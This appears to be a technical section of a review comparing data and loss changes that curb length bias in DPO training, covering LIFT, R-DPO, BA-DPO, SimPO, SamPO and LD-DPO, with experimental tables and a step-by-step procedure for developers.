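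The range of numbers used in training also matters. In one experiment, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences were tested on limits of 1 to 20, with similar gaps for other constraints. They scored consistently lower than models trained on the same range as the test, while models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the matched models or better. LIFT's models kept to limits far below most of those in training, but any answer that was short enough passed that test. Drawing some of LIFT's limits from outside the lengths in the dataset would be a simple precaution.

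The closest comparison with LIFT is a DPO run by Pyatkin and colleagues on 31,751 pairs, in which the chosen answer met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. The run started from a model already trained with DPO. It lowered the IFEval score slightly, from 81.1% to 79.7%, and raised the IFBench score from 25.5% to 29.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts reached 89.7% on IFEval and 30.6% on IFBench. The DPO run used a β of 5, fifty times LIFT's value, which kept the model close to its starting point and may explain the small effect. Pyatkin and colleagues give no AlpacaEval scores for this run, and the AlpacaEval tables in both papers leave out answer lengths, so the four LIFT models remain the main evidence on default length.

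## Choosing between changing the data and changing the loss

A developer whose model has become too wordy can also change the DPO loss instead of the preference pairs. Length affects training through the labels, which tend to favor longer answers, and through the implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens. Most changes to the loss address only one of these, which helps explain why they do well in some experiments and badly in others.

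### Five changes to the loss

In the formulas below, *u* is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and |*y*| is the length of answer *y* in tokens. Ordinary DPO minimizes −log σ(*u*).

R-DPO, the loss that Park and colleagues proposed, adds a fixed amount α for each token by which the chosen answer is longer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

R-DPO's added term gives a pair less effect on the model when the longer answer wins and more when the shorter one wins, because the term already accounts for part of the preference for a longer answer. This counteracts length bias in the labels but does not change the sum over tokens.

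BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, also works on the labels, but it learns the size of the correction:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

The developer chooses an attribute, such as being markedly longer than the other answer, and sets δ to 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Training fits the number θ alongside the model, and the developer discards θ afterwards. The attribute can also be a quantity, and if it is the token count and θ is fixed in advance, the formula becomes R-DPO's.

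Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

This removes both the sum over tokens and the reference model. The chosen answer's score has to exceed the rejected one's by a margin γ. The loss still gives the preference labels full weight.

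SamPO keeps the reference model and draws equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. If ρ*ₜ* is the log of the trained model's probability for token *t* over the reference model's, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\rho_t-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\rho_t\Big),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

where *S_w* and *S_l* are random samples of each answer's tokens. Lu and colleagues also considered averaging, rescaled by the mean length of the two answers, but preferred sampling because an average hides the variation between tokens. Like SimPO, SamPO acts only on the sum.

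LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, splits the longer answer at the length of the shorter one, *m*, and gives the excess part a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi(y_{\le m}\mid x)+\lambda\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y_{\le m}\mid x)\big]$$

With λ = 1 the loss is DPO, and with λ = 0 it cuts the longer answer to the length of the shorter one. It also acts mainly on the sum, although setting λ above zero deliberately keeps some preference for length.

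The earlier example of two pairs that differ only in length (300 and 100 tokens, β = 0.1) shows how the losses differ. The example omits SimPO because its loss depends on the log-probabilities themselves, not just their changes.

| Loss | Long winner: value inside σ | Gradient weight | Short winner: value inside σ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.3 | 0.21 | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 2.3 | 0.09 | −1.1 | 0.75 |
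| BA-DPO, θ = 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.11 | −0.9 | 0.71 |
| SamPO | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| LD-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

R-DPO and BA-DPO give the short winner about seven times the weight of the long one. SamPO treats the two pairs alike, so if a dataset has three long winners for every short one, the long winners still dominate.

### The sign of R-DPO's length term

Anyone implementing R-DPO should check the sign of its length term. The loss as first printed subtracts α(|*y_w*| − |*y_l*|), but the formula above adds it.

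Park and colleagues start from an objective that penalizes each token by α. The best model under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref·exp((*r* − α|*y*|)/β). Solving for *r* gives a +α|*y*| term, but the printed solution has a minus sign. Their description of the loss, in which pairs with a shorter winner get more weight, is consistent with the plus sign.

In the example, the plus sign cuts the long winner's weight from 0.21 to 0.09, while the minus sign raises it to 0.43, which would encourage long answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports in a footnote that the printed sign had to be reversed, and Meng and colleagues print the plus sign in their list of losses.

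### LIFT-DPO against R-DPO

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* compares length-instruction training with R-DPO on one model, Llama2-70B-Base. Both methods started from the same OpenAssistant pairs. The first three columns of results are for AlpacaEval-LI, where the prompt includes a length limit, and the last two are for ordinary AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training | Violations | Win rate | Words, limit stated | Words, no limit | Length-controlled win rate, no limit |
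|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 | 211 | 13.1% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 63.8% | 5.2% | 217 | 204 | 11.3% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.1 | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 | 187 | 13.6% |
| LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 | 220 | 15.4% |

R-DPO at its stronger setting broke fewer length limits than DPO because it wrote shorter answers whether or not the prompt stated a limit. On ordinary prompts, R-DPO wrote 11% less than DPO. Its answers exceeded the test's limits 48.6% of the time when the prompt did not state them and 45.0% when it did, so stating the limit made little difference. LIFT-DPO wrote shorter answers only when the prompt stated a limit.

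R-DPO's higher win rate, like LIFT-DPO's, comes mostly from fewer violations of the length limit. Among answers within the limit, R-DPO at α = 0.1 won 14.0% of comparisons, about the same as the other two.

R-DPO may have made the answers worse as well as shorter. On the standard MT-Bench questions, the two R-DPO models scored 6.65 and 6.53 out of ten, against 7.45 for DPO and 7.54 for LIFT-DPO. Most of the drop for the stronger setting was in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the score fell from 5.30 to 3.53. This could be partly chance, since there were only 80 questions and one run per setting, and GPT-4, the judge, favors longer answers. But the R-DPO answers were only 8 and 26 words shorter than DPO's on average, which seems too little for that bias to explain a drop of almost a point.

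R-DPO did better in its developers' tests. On Anthropic's dialogues, answers from a model trained with the penalty barely lengthened over two passes through the data, while its win rate kept rising. Its final win rate was higher than the DPO model's, with answers close to half as long. At matched average lengths, the penalty raised win rates by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the Reddit summaries. The comparison run for each dataset used a high β, which shortens answers by keeping the model near its starting point, so the penalty was a better way to shorten answers to the same length.

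### The comparison on MultiPref

*BA-DPO* makes the broadest comparison of changes to the loss. Its length experiments use the roughly 31,000 MultiPref judgments that remain after removing ties. When one answer in a pair is markedly longer, it wins 73% of the time. Every method started from the same model and trained on the same judgments for 1,000 steps with β = 0.1. The table gives the average answer length in tokens on 300 new prompts, averaged over three runs.

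| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, tokens | Held-out gap | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| BA-DPO, θ per annotator around a shared mean | 335 | 0.00 | 347 | 0.05 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length DPO added, and R-DPO removed 77% and 89%. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, and the difference was clear for the smaller model. The runs capped answers at 512 tokens, so the true averages for DPO and SamPO may be higher.

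The held-out gap measures whether the trained model's implicit reward still favors length. Accuracy here is how often, on judgments kept out of training, the implicit reward is higher for the answer the annotator chose. The gap is the accuracy on pairs where one answer is much longer, minus the accuracy on pairs of similar length. A model that has learned the annotators' preference for longer answers predicts their choices better in the first group.

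In separate runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO's accuracy was 64.0% on pairs of different length and 52.1% on pairs of similar length, while BA-DPO's was 52.6% and 51.6%. Chance is 50%, so once the preference for length was gone, the implicit reward barely predicted which answer people liked. A gap of zero between the two accuracies therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to judge quality, since a model that has learned nothing also has a gap of zero. Zero may also be the wrong target, because the votes don't measure how much the extra length is worth.

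### Why R-DPO's gap is negative

R-DPO's gap of −0.04 means its implicit reward matched the annotators' preferences less often when the two answers differed in length. *BA-DPO* interprets this as a reversed bias, with the model now preferring the shorter answer in those pairs.

The likely cause is that R-DPO's penalty grows with every extra token, while the longer answer's advantage in MultiPref is nearly the same at every length gap, at log-odds of about 1. At α = 0.005, the penalty reaches 1 when the answers differ by 200 tokens, so it roughly cancels the annotators' preference for the longer answer. At 400 tokens it is twice that preference, and the model can fit the labels only by ranking the shorter answer higher. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with fixed penalties in reward models.

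At α = 0.02, which *BA-DPO* calls the published strength, the term reaches 1 at 50 tokens. In a single run at that strength, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the reference length. Its accuracy on pairs of different length dropped to 28.7%, close to the roughly 27% it would get by always picking the shorter answer. The judge, a reward model, also scored its answers below those of the reference model.

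No value of α is standard, and a value from one project is a poor guide to another. Park and colleagues used 0.01 for dialogues and 0.05 for summaries, where answers are much shorter. At 0.1, Llama2-70B-Base still gave answers only 11% shorter than DPO's. The different dataset, the much larger model and stopping training when win rates fell may all have weakened the effect in that case.

Despite the negative gap, R-DPO's answers were still slightly longer than the reference model's. Park and colleagues similarly found that a strong penalty made the implicit reward fall with length on answers from the dataset, but not on answers that the trained models wrote, where it still rose with length. Correcting what the model learns from the labels does not fully control the length of its own answers.

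### Why BA-DPO removes only half

The fitted θ ended at about 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger, below the 0.99 implied by the votes alone. At the start of training, when *u* is zero, θ = 0.99 would give each long winner a weight of 0.27 and each short winner 0.73. Since long winners make up 73% of these pairs, the two groups would have equal total weight, as if the developer had balanced the data without discarding any pairs. The total weight instead splits about 55:45 in favor of long winners with θ at 0.8, and about 57:43 at 0.7, so some of the labels' bias toward length remains.

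The sum over tokens is another plausible reason for BA-DPO's much smaller effect on length. *BA-DPO* also tested the method on names, which hardly affect length, by adding signatures to many of the answers in about 7,000 UltraFeedback pairs and simulating 60 annotators who favored certain names. DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96 in the smaller model, and BA-DPO with a shared θ brought it back to 0.55. Across both models and both name attributes, gender and race, the method removed 81 to 95% of DPO's shift. This test was easier than MultiPref because the simulated votes followed exactly the model of bias that BA-DPO assumes, but the gap between the results for names and length fits the idea that labels are only part of the cause of length bias.

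A length attribute defined by a ratio also misses some of the skew. For example, BA-DPO applies no correction when a 280-word answer beats a 200-word one, because the ratio is below 1.5.

Annotator identities mattered little. One shared θ did about as well as a shared mean with a deviation for each annotator, so a developer with anonymous votes can use the single θ and get nearly the same result. With a separate θ for each of the 227 annotators and no shared mean, BA-DPO removed only 17% of the added length, and 16% when the identities were shuffled. Each separate θ changes only in response to its own annotator's votes, so their average moves too slowly to absorb the bias before the model does.

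### Removing the sum without correcting the labels

The SamPO result conflicts with the claim by Lu and colleagues that their loss significantly reduces verbosity. Their abstract reports gains of 5 to 12% over DPO across three models. The data may explain part of the conflict. They used UltraFeedback for two of the three models, and in that dataset the chosen response is longer about as often as the rejected one, so DPO's sum over tokens may cause much of the growth in length there. MultiPref's labels strongly favour longer responses, which SamPO does not correct.

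SamPO may make the imbalance worse through the token that ends each answer, although no experiment seems to have tested this. SamPO keeps every token of the shorter answer, including its end token. If the other answer is three times as long, SamPO keeps only one in three of its tokens, so it usually drops the end token. If the longer answer wins 73 of 100 such pairs, all weighted equally, training lowers the probability of stopping after the shorter answer in 73 pairs and raises it in 27. It raises the probability of stopping after the longer answer in only about 24 pairs and lowers it in 9. In ordinary DPO, a net 46 pairs against stopping after the shorter answer are balanced by a net 46 in favour of stopping after the longer one. Under SamPO the second figure falls to about 15, which leaves a net effect of about 31 against stopping. Lowering LD-DPO's λ towards zero would have a similar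 effect.

SimPO's effect on answer length varied by model, although Meng and colleagues state that it does not significantly lengthen answers. On AlpacaEval, SimPO shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average answer from 1,899 characters to 1,825, about the same as DPO (1,837). It lengthened Gemma-2-9B-it's average answer by 17%, from 1,571 characters to 1,833. A stronger reward model labeled the pairs for Gemma, and its labels may have favored longer answers.

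Their comparison with R-DPO uses two versions of Mistral 7B. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and then the raw one.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by Meng and colleagues | 8.4%, 6.2% | 15.1%, 12.5% | 17.4%, 12.8% | 21.5%, 20.8% |
| Mistral's own Instruct version | 17.1%, 14.7% | 26.8%, 24.9% | 27.3%, 24.5% | 32.1%, 34.8% |

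SimPO scored best for both models, but it also drops the reference model and adds a margin, so its gains cannot be credited to length averaging alone. For the Instruct version, SimPO's raw win rate was higher than its length-controlled rate, which usually means its answers are longer than the baseline's. R-DPO's length-controlled rate was 2.3 and 0.5 points higher than DPO's on the two models, while its raw rate was almost the same.

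Normalization alone is probably not enough either. Geng and colleagues used a length-normalized loss by default, and their model still exaggerated a difference in headings, so a model trained with this loss may also exaggerate a difference in length.

### Pressure that moves into formatting

A model trained not to win by length can instead learn other features that correlate with winning. In MultiPref, the obvious candidate is Markdown formatting, which the annotators favored about as strongly as length.

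At α = 0.005, 63.4% of the smaller model's answers contained Markdown under R-DPO, against 61.8% under DPO and 58.3% for the reference, but DPO's rate varied by about five points between runs. At α = 0.02, R-DPO's answers collapsed to 138 tokens and its Markdown rate reached 70.0%, against 62.0% for DPO from the same starting model. *BA-DPO* concludes that the pressure on length had moved to Markdown. The evidence is thin because it comes from one run. The measurement also reweights the answers to match the lengths of the reference model's, so with answers this short it depends heavily on the few long ones.

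In the names experiment, when the researchers declared gender but not race, the model still signed with the favored race's names almost every time. BA-DPO also removed only 28% of the gender shift, against 89% with both attributes declared. A first name carries both attributes, so correcting one alone is harder than correcting length separately from Markdown. Still, a developer should declare every attribute with a strong skew.

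In a dataset balanced by length, Markdown can still appear mostly in the preferred responses, and discarding pairs by length may raise or lower that share. Computing the Markdown skew before and after balancing takes a few lines of code.

### The comparison that is missing

*BA-DPO* reports many controls in its appendices, such as shuffled annotators and different starting values for θ, but no model trained on length-balanced pairs. The LIFT experiments do not include one either. Neither study therefore shows whether resampling MultiPref or OpenAssistant would have worked as well as a new loss.

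The relabelling studies come closest to comparing a change in the data with a change in the loss. Chen and colleagues found that corrected labels beat R-DPO, while Kim and colleagues found little difference. In both studies the model wrote the new answers, so we can't conclude much from either result about a fixed dataset of human votes.

The missing experiment would compare five setups, with three runs of each: DPO on all the MultiPref judgments, DPO on a length-balanced subset, DPO on a random subset of the same size, BA-DPO on all the judgments, and a length-normalized loss on the balanced subset. *BA-DPO* reports 70 to 150 minutes per run for its smaller model on one A100 GPU, so the 15 runs would take only 18 to 38 hours.

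### Costs in data, tuning and compute

| Repair | Pairs lost | New settings | Extra compute | Length control by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Up to the full surplus of long winners | Bins and target split | None | No |
| Relabelling the model's own answers | None | Penalty, set without training | Several answers per prompt, plus scoring | No |
| LIFT | Near-ties, from the added pairs only | Range and wording of limits | Up to 2.9 times as many pairs | Yes |
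| R-DPO | None | α | Almost none | No |
| BA-DPO | None | Attribute and learning rate of θ | Almost none | No |
| SimPO | None | β and γ | Less than DPO | No |
| SamPO | None | None | Almost none | No |
| LD-DPO | None | λ | Almost none | No |

An even split of MultiPref would require discarding 27% of its judgments, which BA-DPO avoids. Discarding data matters less in a dataset as large and repetitive as UltraFeedback, where training on a random 30% of the pairs did little harm.

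Changes to the loss take longer to tune than changes to the data. A developer can check the balance of a resampled dataset in seconds, but learns whether α is right only after training and generating answers. BA-DPO fits its own correction, but if the language model learns much faster than θ, the model absorbs the bias first. With the names data and a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model), BA-DPO removed 93% of the gender shift at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 72% at four times that rate.

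SimPO saves less memory than it seems to. *BA-DPO* computed the reference model's log-probabilities once, stored them and reused them for every method, so DPO did not need a second model in memory either.

### Combining repairs

Balanced pairs and a length-normalized loss should combine well because balancing corrects length bias in the preference labels, while normalization corrects the bias from summing log-probabilities over tokens. Geng and colleagues used both in their equal-count run, and the result is encouraging, though they balanced the number of headings rather than length. If some length skew remains after balancing, averaging the log-probabilities is probably better than SamPO's sampling because of the end-token problem.

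Correcting for length bias in both the data and the loss can overshoot. On balanced pairs, R-DPO's fixed α would still favor short winners and could push answers below the reference length. BA-DPO carries less risk because there is little length bias for θ to fit when long and short answers win equally often.

The log-odds that the longer answer wins are −0.31 over LIFT's whole mixture but +0.56 among the pairs without a length limit, so a single θ fitted to the whole mixture would tend to have the wrong sign for ordinary prompts. R-DPO's penalty would also weaken the pairs in which a longer answer wins within a loose limit, which teach the model to match its length to the stated number. For both losses, the simplest fix is to omit the length term on pairs that state a limit.

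LD-DPO fits length-instructed pairs poorly. When one answer meets the length limit and the other exceeds it, the words over the limit always come after the point where the shorter answer ends. LD-DPO gives less weight to words past that point, so the model would learn less from the violation.

### A decision procedure

The following order fits the evidence, although several steps are judgement calls because nobody has compared the main options side by side.

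1. Decide whether users need different lengths for the same request. If they do, and the model often breaks stated limits, add length-instructed pairs. The experiments on four Llama models support this well, and no change to the loss can replace it, since the loss does not tell the model what length the user wants.
2. Measure the length skew on the pairs that state no limit, for each type of prompt, along with the Markdown skew. If outside evidence shows that longer answers are better for some prompts, leave those pairs alone.
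3. If long and short answers win about equally often, and by similar margins, but DPO still lengthens the model's answers, switch to a length-normalized loss. The tests of SamPO on UltraFeedback support this, and its failure on MultiPref is a reason not to rely on it when the labels are skewed.
4. If the labels are skewed, correct them in one way only. With plenty of pairs, match the length differences bin by bin, because a developer can inspect the result before training. With few pairs, use BA-DPO with a single θ. This choice is a judgement about cost, since no experiment shows that either gives better answers.
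5. If R-DPO is the only practical option, set the first α by dividing the log-odds that the longer answer wins by the typical length difference in tokens. For log-odds of 1 and a difference of 200 tokens, that gives 0.005. Then train at half and double that value. The rule comes from arithmetic and one dataset, so the training runs should decide.
6. Compare the trained model with the reference model on prompts without a limit. Check median length by prompt type, the share of answers with Markdown, and quality at matched length. If answers have become shorter than the reference model's, weaken the correction, unless the reference model was already too wordy.
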